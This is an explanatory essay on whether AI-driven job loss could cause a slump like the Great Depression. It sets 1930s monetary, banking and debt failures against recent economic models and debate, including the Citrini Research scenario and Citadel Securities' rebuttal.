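# Could AI cause an economic collapse like the Great Depression? Job loss, institutions and the record of past automation

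## What failed in the Great Depression

The Great Depression was the longest and deepest slump of the modern industrial economy. Economic historian Gary Richardson's *The Great Depression* dates its start in the United States to August 1929 and its lowest point to March 1933. Output and employment did not fully recover until the Second World War. The contraction spread worldwide, and in Germany it helped bring the Nazis to power. Economists reserve the word "depression" for a deep fall in output and employment that lasts for years. An ordinary recession is shallower and usually ends within a year or two.

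The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into paid work has revived the question of whether machines could take over jobs fast enough to cause a collapse like the Great Depression. A useful comparison with the 1930s depends on knowing what failed then. Most economists now attribute the Depression to problems with money, banks and debt, and to institutions that made a recession far worse than it need have been, although some people at the time blamed machines.

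### How far the economy fell

Real GDP, the country's total output adjusted for price changes, fell 29 per cent from 1929 to 1933, according to the St. Louis Fed's *How Bad Was the Great Depression?* Consumer prices fell by 25 per cent and wholesale prices by about a third. Between 1930 and 1933 about 7,000 banks failed, close to one in three. Law & Liberty's *Causes of the Great Depression* gives more than 9,000 for 1929 to 1933, so the total depends on which years and closures one includes.

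In the official series, 47.6 million Americans had civilian jobs in 1929 and 38.8 million in 1933, a loss of nearly a fifth. The unemployment rate is less certain. The usual figure, a quarter of the labour force, goes back to the statistician Stanley Lebergott, whose *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* (1957) counted people on government emergency work as unemployed because they lacked regular jobs. The later version of that series gives rates of 25.2 per cent for 1933 and 17.0 per cent for 1936. Darby's *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* (1975) counted workers on the federal programmes as employed because the programmes offered 24 to 40 hours a week at competitive wages. This lowers the 1933 rate only slightly, to 24.3 per cent, but lowers the 1936 rate to 10.1 per cent. Darby also calculated a looser version that counts people on state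 and local work relief as employed, which lowers the 1933 rate to 20.9 per cent, but he did not favour it because those people generally worked only a few hours a week.

The depth of the slump is therefore fairly secure, but the speed of the recovery depends on whether people in federal relief jobs count as unemployed. Darby thought that these jobs had largely crowded out other jobs. A 1978 reply, *Three-and-a-Half Million Workers Never Were Lost*, rejected full displacement. If the reply is right, many of the 3.7 million people on federal emergency work in 1936 would otherwise have had no job, and Lebergott's higher unemployment figure is the better guide to how few regular jobs there were.

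### Spending, wages and work

Aggregate demand is total spending in an economy by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. One person's spending is another's income, so a cut can spread. How far it spreads depends partly on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar of income that people spend. If that share is 80%, people who lose a dollar of income spend 80 cents less. When a factory lays off workers who together earned $100 a week, shops then lose $80 a week in sales. The people who earn their living from those shops cut their own spending by $64, and each further round of cuts is smaller. Savings, benefits and borrowing normally limit the fall in spending, but between 1929 and 1933 these protections were weak and some of them failed.

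Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to machines or software, and reinstatement is the creation of new tasks that need people. A spreadsheet displaces the clerk who added up columns and creates work for the analyst who uses it to build forecasts. Technological unemployment occurs when labour-saving methods spread faster than displaced workers find other work. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, may fall as well when this happens.

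The economic harm people fear from AI differs from that of the early 1930s, when output collapsed and factories stood idle. An economy that automated very quickly might produce more than before but pay out less of it in wages. Aggregate demand would then depend on what the owners did with their gains.

In both cases much turns on institutions, meaning the lasting sets of rules and bodies that organise economic or political life, such as a currency system, a central bank or a scheme of relief. Hard times alone do not show that an institution has failed. Three tests do:

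1. The institution could not do its job under the shock.
2. It made the shock worse.
3. Nobody changed it in time, that is, before most of the damage was done.

Meeting either of the first two, together with the third, counts as institutional failure.

### The gold standard

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. Most large countries suspended that promise during the First World War and restored it in the 1920s. Bernanke and James (1991), in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, explain how the restored system passed deflation, a general fall in prices, from one country to another. A country losing gold had to shrink its money supply or run out of reserves and break its promise. A country gaining gold was supposed to expand its money supply, but nothing forced it to, so the system tended to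 reduce the money supply overall. Reserve laws made this worse, because where a central bank had to hold gold worth 40 per cent of its liabilities, each dollar of gold it lost could mean cutting the money supply by $2.50.

In 1928 and 1929 the two countries with the most gold, the United States and France, both adopted deflationary policies. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tightened credit, largely to slow speculation in shares. France took in gold without letting it raise prices, and its share of the gold held by 24 countries grew from about 15 per cent in 1928 to 32 per cent in 1932. Germany, Japan and Britain were among the countries that lost gold. A central bank that tried to loosen credit on its own lost gold at once and had to raise interest rates again. Prices in the gold-standard countries fell by about 13 per cent in 1930 and by about as much again in 1931.

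The second test is whether the gold standard made the shock worse. The evidence is unusually good because countries left gold at different times. Britain, Sweden, Norway and Denmark left in September 1931, the United States in 1933 and France in 1936. Between 1932 and 1935, industrial production grew about seven percentage points a year faster in the countries off gold than in those still on it. Governments did not choose their dates at random, but the countries that left in 1931 had been doing slightly worse than the holdouts until then, which counts against the idea that some other strength explains the gap. The mechanism is less certain. Bernanke and James expected the countries that left to have expanded their money supplies faster straight away, but the data for 1932 show only a minor difference.

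### The Federal Reserve and the bank panics

By the autumn of 1930 the American downturn had lasted fifteen months, the average length of the previous three, and a recovery looked likely. Then banks began to fail in clusters. Richardson's *Banking Panics of 1930-31* begins with Caldwell and Company, a financial group in Nashville whose leaders lost heavily on securities and drained cash from the companies they controlled. One of its main banks closed on 7 November. Within a few weeks hundreds of banks had suspended operations, and on 11 December the fourth-largest bank in New York City closed.

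Banks are vulnerable to panics of this kind because they lend out most of their deposits and cannot call the loans back quickly. If enough depositors fear that a bank will fail and withdraw their money, the bank has to sell assets quickly at a loss, which can cause the failure they feared. American banks were especially exposed because most of the roughly 24,000 were small and nearly 16,000 did not belong to the Federal Reserve System. The non-member banks kept most of their reserves as deposits in larger banks, which might be facing runs of their own. They also counted cheques still in the post as cash. Richardson (2013), in *Banking Crises and the Federal Reserve as a Lender of Last Resort*, estimates that such "fictitious reserves" probably made up more than half of non-member banks' reserves.

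Congress had created the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly to act as a lender of last resort, which lends to sound banks when their depositors panic. The heads of its twelve regional banks disagreed about whether to do this. Some accepted the role, but others believed in the "real bills" doctrine, under which a central bank should lend less when business shrinks. A few thought weak banks should fail.

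Evidence from Mississippi suggests that emergency loans could save banks, rather than just delay the failure of banks whose borrowers could no longer repay. The border between two Federal Reserve districts cut the state in half, creating something close to an experiment. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) compares the southern half, where the Atlanta Fed lent quickly during the 1930 panic, with the northern half, where the St. Louis Fed held back. In the south, a larger share of banks survived, lending held up better and trade shrank less. From July 1930 to July 1931, the raw count of state-chartered banks fell from 105 to 96 (9 per cent) in the Atlanta half and from 154 to 126 (18 per cent) in the St. Louis half. The St. Louis Fed relaxed its lending rules in July 1931, and over the next two years the two halves lost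 banks at nearly the same rate.

This evidence has limits. Bank examiners' records, which Richardson also studied, show that some banks were short of cash while others were insolvent, and that insolvency became the main threat as the slump deepened, so early lending would have done the most good. The importance of the first panic is also disputed. The encyclopedia entry *Banking Panics (1930–1933)* reports a consensus that it was a regional event without perceptible national effects, with four of the twelve Federal Reserve districts accounting for 80 per cent of the closures. That would move the turning point to 1931, but it would do little to improve the Federal Reserve's record, because the Fed failed to stop the two national panics that followed in the autumn of 1931 and the winter of 1933.

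The Federal Reserve most plainly failed the third test, whether anyone changed the institution in time. Its founders knew that small banks had weak reserves but solved the problem only for banks that chose to join. In the autumn of 1931, with banks failing, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to defend the gold standard. In the spring of 1932, with new authority from Congress, it expanded the money supply aggressively and with apparent success, but changed course after a few months. From the autumn of 1930 to the winter of 1933, the money supply fell by nearly 30 per cent. Congress introduced deposit insurance and rebuilt the Federal Reserve through laws passed in 1933 and 1935, after the whole banking system had shut down.

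How free the Federal Reserve was to act is still debated. Bernanke and James cite the economist Peter Temin's view that a central bank committed to gold had little choice but to let banks fail. The Mississippi comparison is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view, because the Atlanta and St. Louis Federal Reserve Banks operated under the same gold standard. But making emergency loans from one regional bank is a much smaller undertaking than reversing a national deflation.

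### Lost credit and heavier debts

Bank failures hurt the rest of the economy in two ways. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz famously argued in 1963 that they shrink the money supply. Bank deposits are money, so when the public hoards cash and surviving banks build up reserves, there is less money and prices fall. *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* (Bernanke, 1983) argued that bank failures also disrupt lending, because much of what a bank knows about which local farmers, shopkeepers and households are good borrowers exists nowhere else. Between 5.6 and 12.9 per cent of operating banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933, and the survivors moved their money into assets they could sell quickly. In October 1931 alone, outstanding bank loans fell by an amount equal to 31 per cent of that month's personal income. The gap in interest rates between riskier corporate bonds and government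 bonds rose from 2.5 percentage points in 1929–30 to nearly 8 in mid-1932.

Most large corporations had enough cash to operate without bank loans, so Bernanke doubts that lost credit did much to reduce the economy's capacity to produce. Instead, it reduced aggregate demand, because households and small firms that could not borrow, or could borrow only at very high rates, bought less. He tested this by fitting equations to monthly data from the years between the wars. Unexpected changes in money or prices accounted for no more than half of the fall in output between mid-1930 and March 1933. The equations explained output markedly better once he added the deposits of failed banks and the debts of failed businesses. He called this tentative confirmation of his theory, which was not meant to explain the first year of the slump.

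Debt did damage even where banks stayed open. Canada had no serious bank runs, yet its farmers, homeowners and paper mills defaulted in large numbers and its lenders pulled back. In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), the American economist Irving Fisher argued that two conditions, too much debt and then falling prices, mattered more in great depressions than all other causes together. In his account, distressed borrowers sell assets to repay their loans, and as they repay, bank deposits shrink and prices fall. Lower prices cut businesses' profits and net worth, so some go bankrupt while others reduce output and lay off workers. People lose confidence and hoard cash, and prices fall again while debts stay fixed in dollars.

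Fixed debt payments make a fall in income more damaging, even when prices fall too. A household that earns $1,500 a year and pays $300 on its mortgage has $1,200 left for everything else. If its income falls by a third, to $1,000, the mortgage payments rise from 20 to 30 per cent of income, and the amount left falls by 42 per cent, to $700. If prices have also fallen by a quarter, that $700 buys what $933 bought before, so the household can buy 22 per cent less. A neighbour with the same loss of income but no debt can buy only 11 per cent less.

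Fisher estimated that by March 1933 repayments and defaults had reduced the country's debts by about 20 per cent, but each dollar bought about 75 per cent more goods. The real burden of debt had therefore risen by about 40 per cent (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40). He wrote, "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe." Bernanke collected other evidence of the heavier burden. Interest and repayments rose from 9 per cent of national income in 1929 to 19.8 per cent in 1932–33. At the start of 1933 the owners of 45 per cent of American farms were behind on their payments. A year later, a survey of 22 cities found that the share of mortgaged owner-occupied homes in default ranged from 21 per cent in Richmond, Virginia, to 62 per cent in Cleveland.

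Falling prices shift wealth from borrowers to lenders, which hurts the economy as a whole if borrowers cut their spending by more than lenders raise theirs. Bernanke adds that as debtors neared insolvency they had less collateral to offer, so lenders turned away even people with sound plans. Prices also fell sharply in the recession of the early 1920s, without mass insolvency, but Americans owed far less then. Urban mortgages grew from $11 billion in 1920 to $27 billion in 1929. Fisher traced much of the borrowing of the 1920s to new inventions and the profits that investors expected from them.

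Debt deflation is a persuasive explanation with weaker direct statistical support. Bernanke and James lacked the data to measure it across countries, and could say only that their other explanations left much of the effect of falling prices unexplained. However, Fisher made a testable prediction that a depression would spread mainly through a shared currency standard and largely spare a country that kept its prices stable. The record of the countries that left the gold standard fits that prediction well.

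### Relief for the unemployed

Americans who lost their jobs in 1930 had no national unemployment insurance. Relief came from cities, states and charities, but a city's tax receipts fell just as more of its people needed help. Modern economies have automatic stabilisers, which are taxes and benefits that support spending in a slump without a new law.

This system was too small to pass the first test, whether it could do its job. According to Darby, work relief, which paid people for public jobs, reached about 20,000 people in 1930, when 4.3 million were unemployed. In 1932 it reached 592,000, or roughly one for every twenty of the 12.1 million unemployed. These figures understate relief as a whole, because other families received help without working for it. But even those on work relief received little. In 1933 the average state work-relief recipient earned about $198 over the year, less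 than a fifth of ordinary full-time pay.

In July 1932 Congress let a federal lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, advance money to the states for relief, and later waived repayment. By then many of the governments that were supposed to help the unemployed were struggling with their own debts. Bernanke reports that as of March 1934, three states and 37 of the 310 cities with more than 30,000 people had defaulted.

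## The case that AI could cause a depression

The argument that AI could cause a depression centres on a feedback loop in spending. A firm replaces staff with software because it is cheaper. The people it lays off spend less, so other firms sell less. Those firms then have to cut costs, which they can do by replacing their own staff. After 1929, deflation, bank failures and debt drove the fall in aggregate demand. In this account, the fall would start with lost wages, possibly while the technology was working well and profits were rising.

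In the past, new kinds of work have usually stopped such a loop, although the economist Joseph Stiglitz has argued that a similar one among farmers helped cause the Depression. People who fear a repeat doubt that new work would arrive in time. A clerk displaced by a spreadsheet could learn to build forecasts, but if an AI system can build them too, that option disappears or at least pays less. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay from the investment research firm Citrini Research, makes this point most bluntly: AI "improves at the very tasks humans would redeploy to".

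The danger also depends on how quickly AI displaces workers. Over thirty years, much of the displacement can happen as older workers retire and younger ones choose other careers, but over three years, most of it has to happen through layoffs of people with rent and mortgages to pay. Unemployment benefits are designed for people who will soon return to similar work, and mortgage lenders count on borrowers with good salaries keeping them. Both assumptions would be wrong if many professional jobs disappeared quickly and permanently.

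### Why firms would not hold back

Firms that sell to the public depend on their customers' wages, so they should see the danger of widespread layoffs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an economy in which every firm sees this danger but still automates too much.

Their model has one sector with N identical firms. Each firm has the same number of tasks and starts with one worker on each. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves

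s = w − c.

Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's product. People who lose their jobs recover a share η of the lost wage through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore takes away sales worth

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Automation also has an integration cost. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to automate. If a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where k determines how steeply the cost rises.

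A firm deciding whether to automate one more task keeps the whole saving s. The lost sales, however, fall on all N firms equally, so the firm bears only ℓ/N of them. It goes on automating until the integration cost uses up what is left of the saving:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms could choose together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop earlier:

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

(Neither share can go below zero or above one.) The two shares differ by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. This gap is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and it grows with the number of competitors.

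The first formula does not include rivals' decisions. A firm that holds back from automating still loses sales when its rivals automate, and it also gives up the savings. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by automating but all are worse off when they all do. An agreement to hold back would not last, because every member would gain by breaking it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, workers spend half their income in the sector, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, and k is 1. The saving s is then 0.7 and the lost sales ℓ are 0.35.

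| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Each firm's gain over no automation (% of original wage bill) | Fall in workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all choosing together | 35% | 6.1 | 24.5% |
| Two | 52.5% | 4.6 | 36.8% |
| Five | 63% | 2.2 | 44.1% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

With very many firms, competition leaves profits where they would have been if nobody had automated, while workers lose about half their income. If workers spent 80 per cent of their income in the sector instead of half, firms would still automate 70 per cent of tasks, but each firm's profit would fall by an amount equal to about 15 per cent of its original wage bill.

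More capable AI does not get firms out of the trap. If AI lets a firm produce more as well as more cheaply, the firm has another reason to automate, because it can take customers from its rivals. When every firm does this, the gains cancel out.

These results fall short of a depression because output in the basic model never drops. Every firm makes as much as before, and the price falls until buyers take all of it, so the damage is lost jobs, lost pay and lower prices. Cheaper goods would partly offset households' lost pay, but falling prices also make fixed debts harder to repay, as Fisher argued in 1933. The model contains no debts, so a version with mortgages and business loans might produce something closer to the slump of the 1930s.

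### Falling wages and spending by owners

The basic model assumes that wages are fixed and that the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions.

When workers lose their jobs, wages tend to fall, which makes people cheaper relative to machines and slows automation. In one of the paper's examples, with seven firms, the wage falls by 5 per cent for every 10 per cent of tasks automated. Firms then automate 44 per cent of tasks, compared with 65 per cent at a fixed wage. The joint optimum also falls, from 35 to 26 per cent, so firms still automate too much. The lower wage saves some jobs, but everyone still employed earns 22 per cent less, and workers' total income falls by about 46 per cent, almost exactly as much as with fixed wages.

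Spending by owners is a more serious challenge to the argument. If owners spend a share h of their profits in the sector, some of the saving from automation returns as demand, so each automated task reduces sales by ℓ − hs. In the worked example, this loss falls to zero when h is one half, the same share that workers spend of their wages. Automation then no longer reduces demand, leaving integration costs aside. With five firms, each would still automate about 58 per cent of tasks, which is more than is best for them jointly, but the spending loop would be much weaker.

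Recycling cannot work in the model when ℓ is larger than s, because owners would have to spend more than they gain. This happens when AI is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. Most of the lost wage then goes to pay for the AI, and the model treats that money as gone from the sector. In a whole economy, that money becomes income for others, including the people who build data centres and power stations. But as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out, a one-sector model also leaves out how layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others.

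*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that extra spending by investors and by workers who benefit from AI offsets 85.8 per cent of the demand lost from workers exposed to AI.

The model is equally sensitive to η, the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, firms automate the right amount. If they move into better-paid work, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a value below one is realistic, because past layoffs have caused large and lasting losses of earnings. They do not claim that firms are already in the trap, which would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs. When they wrote, in March 2026, displacement had not been large or fast enough to produce that pattern.

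Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, give expectations a larger role. Their model economy can settle into a state where firms use AI to help their staff, payrolls are large and customers are plentiful, or one where firms automate and demand is weak. A firm with AI-assisted staff earns more from each additional customer, but an automated firm needs fewer customers to break even, so automation suits a weak market. Firms change their methods at different times, so the first to move must guess what the rest will do. If they expect a wave of automation, they automate too, and the weak demand that follows confirms their expectation. The same economy could also recover if firms expected others to keep their staff. Because such a slump would be partly self-fulfilling, a credible promise to support demand might prevent it. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, optimism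 makes no difference, and only a tax on automation fully removes the incentive to automate too much.

### From lost wages to falling consumption

A model with a single period cannot show a spiral, because a spiral takes time. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, follows the American labour share over a decade. Three forces move it in Chen's model. AI replaces workers directly, disappointing sales push firms to replace more of them, and new tasks bring some labour income back. Depending on the balance, the economy ends up in one of three regimes:

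- New tasks appear at least as fast as AI removes old ones, and the labour share holds steady or rises.
- Displacement wins but slows down, and the labour share settles at a lower level.
- Weak sales and automation feed each other so strongly that, without government action, the labour share heads towards zero.

Chen assumes that people spend 85 cents of each dollar of labour income but only 15 cents of each dollar of capital income, so spending falls when the labour share does. If output stays the same and the labour share drops from 56 to 46 per cent, consumption falls by about 13 per cent. Chen acknowledges that studies put spending at 30 to 40 cents of each dollar of capital income. At 35 cents, the same drop in the labour share cuts consumption by about 8 per cent, so the 15-cent assumption makes the fall in consumption more than 50 per cent larger.

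The effect on spending also depends on which workers lose income. The top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending. Many of them work in offices, where AI exposure is high, meaning that AI could do or assist with many of their tasks. If the top fifth lost 10 per cent of their income and cut their spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by 4.7 to 6.5 per cent. Job losses among low-paid workers would reduce spending much less than the same number among high earners. Citrini Research supposes that high earners would use their savings to keep up appearances for two or three quarters. That would delay the fall in consumption and its appearance in official statistics, but if the lost salaries never returned, spending would still fall as savings ran out.

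Chen simulates two scenarios of fast AI progress with no new policy. If AI capability grows by 20 per cent a year, consumption falls by a cumulative 5 to 12 per cent over ten years. If it grows by 40 per cent a year, consumption falls by 15 to 30 per cent. Chen compares the milder scenario with the recession of 2007 to 2009, when Chen puts the fall at 5 per cent, but that recession lasted eighteen months. A 12 per cent fall over ten years averages 1.3 per cent a year, and a 30 per cent fall averages 3.5 per cent. American output fell by 29 per cent in the four years after 1929. Chen's harshest case is comparable in size but much slower, which would give governments more time to respond.

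Chen leaves the effect on GDP open, because AI could raise output while households bought less. Citrini Research calls this "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts without reaching the consumer economy. But someone still has to buy that output, and consumption makes up about 68 per cent of American GDP. A 12 per cent fall in consumption would therefore remove about 8 per cent of GDP unless business investment, government spending or exports rose to fill the gap. A boom in data centres might fill it for a time, which would keep output figures healthy while households were in a depression.

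The explosive regime rests on weaker ground than the consumption arithmetic. To show when the labour share would settle down and when it would run away, Chen looks at small departures from a steady level. In the printed proof, a departure changes at a rate equal to its own size multiplied by

−(d·f′ − ρ′ + βc̄).

Here d·f′ stands for direct displacement by AI, ρ′ for the response of new tasks and βc̄ for the feedback from weak sales. A steady level is stable if this multiplier is negative, because departures from it then shrink. As printed, a larger d·f′ makes the multiplier more negative, so faster displacement makes the economy more stable. In the text, Chen concludes the opposite, that the economy is stable only if displacement is not too large. The feedback term has the same fault, because weak sales should push a falling labour share further down, but with the printed sign they pull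 it back up.

Chen also gives a formula for the pace of AI progress beyond which displacement becomes explosive. Chen says the formula follows from setting the multiplier to zero, but it does not. With Chen's parameter values, the formula puts the threshold at 44 per cent a year or slightly more, yet the scenario that Chen presents as explosive uses 40 per cent. The feedback in the model also depends on firms being surprised by weak sales. They automate faster when sales fall short of what they expected, so this effect disappears once they learn to expect weak sales. A spiral may still be possible, but Chen has not proved where it would begin.

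The simulations do not rely on the proof, but their results depend heavily on the values Chen chose. When Chen ran the model 2,000 times with values drawn at random, new tasks absorbed the displacement in the median run. In about 14 per cent of runs, demand fell short by more than 30 per cent. That figure reflects the ranges Chen chose for the values and is not an estimate of the chance of a crisis. Chen calls the exercise a stress test and says that a crisis requires strong feedback, fast adoption and concentrated consumer spending at the same time.

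Chen's evidence that the loop has already started is thin. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But the same groups had lagged between 2015 and 2019, before the release of ChatGPT. The estimate of the additional slowdown is too imprecise to rule out chance, and employment growth has no clear link to exposure.

### The fictional crisis of 2028

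An essay written as a fictional memo to investors brought the loop to a wide audience. Citrini Research published it on 22 February 2026 with the investor Alap Shah, who had suggested the idea. The memo is dated 30 June 2028 and is described in its preface as "a scenario, not a prediction".

The scenario begins in the software industry. During 2026, companies discover that AI coding tools can reproduce the software they rent, and they bargain for lower prices. Software firms charge by the number of users, so they lose more revenue when their customers lay off staff. As their share prices fall, they cut their own workforces and put the savings into AI. By 2027, shoppers have AI agents that compare every price and avoid card fees, which ruins businesses that depend on commissions and on customers not shopping around. Laid-off professionals move into service jobs and drive down pay there. One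 product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Losses then spread to private lenders and begin to threaten mortgages.

The essay answers the objection that weak sales would force companies to stop buying AI. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by 14 per cent. A company in trouble can therefore save money by buying more AI, so a slump could speed up automation. This is probably the most persuasive part of the scenario, but it leaves out what happens to the $30 million that no longer goes to employees. Half goes to AI suppliers, and half stays with the company or its customers. The economy shrinks only if the people who receive that money spend much less of it than the employees did, which the essay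 assumes.

In the scenario, by June 2028 American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its peak, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56 to 46 per cent in four years. The unemployment rate is close to the actual peak after the financial crisis, 10.0 per cent in October 2009, and less than half of Lebergott's figure for 1933, 25.2 per cent. Measured by unemployment, the scenario is closer to the Great Recession than to the Great Depression.

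Unemployment would understate the harm, because the product manager who drives for Uber counts as employed despite losing three quarters of her income. The memo also describes a slump still in progress, with a possible mortgage crisis ahead. Its claim that this would be worse than a recession rests mainly on how long the slump would last. In an ordinary downturn, builders stop building, interest rates fall and construction eventually resumes. But in Citrini's account, AI keeps getting better and cheaper, so the cause of the layoffs never fades. Interest-rate cuts could ease the strain on lenders without giving employers a reason to hire people back.

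The essay appeared on a Sunday. The next day the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and the Dow Jones index 1.7 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Companies that the essay had named as victims fell much further, with American Express losing 7.2 per cent and Mastercard 5.8 per cent, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

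Other news makes it hard to say how much of this the essay caused. President Trump had raised his latest tariffs over the weekend, and IBM's 13 per cent fall came after the AI company Anthropic announced new coding tools. Investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might hurt for some time. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 had dropped 1.6 per cent on 12 February, ten days before the essay came out. The sell-off is evidence that investors took the danger seriously, but not that the loop would work as described. By 26 February the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarised it as a charge that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics.

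## The case that AI would not cause a depression

The main argument against an AI depression is that a machine that does a job more cheaply makes the economy richer, and somebody receives the gain. Citadel Securities (2026) made this argument in its reply to Citrini Research. The firm trades securities and wrote the reply for professional investors, so it has a stake in the markets it described. But most of the argument's premises are much older than the dispute, and academic work bears on several of them.

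On this view, cheaper production lets people afford more, and the owners of AI spend their profits, invest them or pay tax on them. If total spending still falls short, the central bank makes up the difference. Adoption takes years, expensive computing slows it further, and new kinds of work appear in the meantime.

### Cheaper goods and higher profits

Economists call a technology that lowers costs a positive supply shock, because the economy can produce more from the same people and materials. Suppose a firm pays a worker $20 to help make a $100 product, and AI can do the same work for $5. The worker loses $20, the AI supplier receives $5, and the firm saves $15, which it can keep as profit or pass on as a lower price. If the price falls to $85, customers can spend the other $15 on something else, which creates work for other people. Once the displaced worker finds a new job, the economy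 produces everything it did before, plus whatever the worker now makes.

Competition affects how much of the saving reaches customers. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* (2026), a commentary by the economist Raghuram Rajan with Akhil Rajan, describes two possible outcomes. If many similar AI models compete, AI is cheap, and the firms that use it can cut prices, sell more and create jobs elsewhere. If a few suppliers dominate, they can charge high prices and keep most of the gain for their shareholders and small staffs. The Rajans think current trends favour competition, but accept that even this outcome could devastate white-collar employment.

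Profits are a less dependable source of demand. Citadel Securities accepts that owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, but points out that owners also invest and that governments can tax them. It puts capital spending on AI at $650 billion, about 2 per cent of American GDP. Even the milder of Chen's two scenarios could leave a gap in demand of about 8 per cent of GDP. Investment would have to rise by four times that amount of AI spending to fill the gap, and by more if firms spent the money on imported chips, because imports add to other countries' output.

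A company whose customers are cutting back also has little reason to invest in more capacity. Citadel Securities replies that demand would fall permanently only if investment opportunities disappeared and redistribution kept failing. It expects democratic governments to act before then. They may, but Congress was slow to act after 1929.

### What the national accounts rule out

The reply also accuses Citrini Research of breaking the rules of national accounting. Statisticians can measure GDP as the total value of what the economy produces or as total spending on that output. The two totals match by definition, because the accounts count a firm's unsold goods as its own investment in inventory. Measured output therefore cannot rise while total spending collapses. The accounting point is correct, and it is a fair objection to "ghost GDP" if that phrase means output that nobody buys.

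However, the rule does not cover how much the economy could produce if everyone who wanted a job had one. If an economy's 100 workers produce 100 units of output and AI raises output per worker by 10 per cent, the same workers could produce 110 units.

| | Before AI | Spending keeps up | Spending stays flat | Spending falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible output | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Consumption | 70 | 75 | 66 | 62 |
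| Investment | 15 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Government and net exports | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total spending, equal to actual output | 100 | 110 | 100 | 92 |
| Workers needed | 100 | 100 | 91 | 84 |

The accounts balance in every column. When spending stays flat, GDP looks healthy but nine workers lose their jobs. When spending falls, output is 8 per cent lower than before AI and 16 per cent below what the economy could produce.

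Citadel Securities in effect concedes this, saying that AI could cause a lasting contraction if labour income fell and no investment, government transfers or foreign demand made up for the loss. So the disagreement is about how people, firms and governments would behave, which accounting cannot settle.

Contrary to the reply, a lasting fall in demand would not require machines to replace nearly all labour. The Great Depression happened without that, because debts and bank failures deepened the original fall in spending, and the reply omits both.

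### Interest rates

Another argument against an AI depression, which Citadel Securities does not make, is that a central bank could cut interest rates without much fear of inflation if AI pushed down prices and spending together. Cheaper borrowing would encourage households and firms to spend. The gold standard, which limited such cuts in 1930, is no longer in force.

In a speech that the Federal Reserve published in February 2026, Fed governor Lisa Cook warned that unemployment could rise even as the economy grew strongly if AI raised productivity while people moved between jobs. She said interest-rate cuts might then be unable to help the unemployed much without also adding to inflation. Cook thought education and workforce policy might suit the problem better, according to Kitco's *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* (2026). She also said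 that an AI investment boom could, at least for a while, raise the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

Cook was describing unemployment in a boom, when spending is strong but displaced workers are not suited to the jobs it creates. In a depression, spending is too weak to employ even people with the right skills. Lower interest rates increase spending, so Cook's warning does little to weaken the case against a demand collapse. It does give reason to doubt that a central bank could find work for everyone AI displaced. How far interest rates could fall in a slump is a separate question.

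### How quickly firms adopt AI

Citadel Securities argues that even if AI can improve itself at an accelerating rate, firms will not adopt it that way. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve: slowly while they are expensive and unfamiliar, then faster, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. In the simplest version, the share of firms using a technology at time t is

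A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where m is the date by which half of firms have adopted it and r sets the speed. Adoption takes about 4.4/r years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. If the climb takes thirty years, the fastest year adds less than 4 percentage points. If it takes five years, the fastest year adds about 22.

Both of these are S-curves, so the argument needs evidence that AI's curve will be gradual. Citadel Securities cited survey data from early 2026 in which daily use of AI at work looked stable, but that is a short record for a technology that changes so quickly. The Chicago Booth commentary notes that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, yet the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. It adds that customers want reliable service, which favours established firms with proven procedures even when their technology is old.

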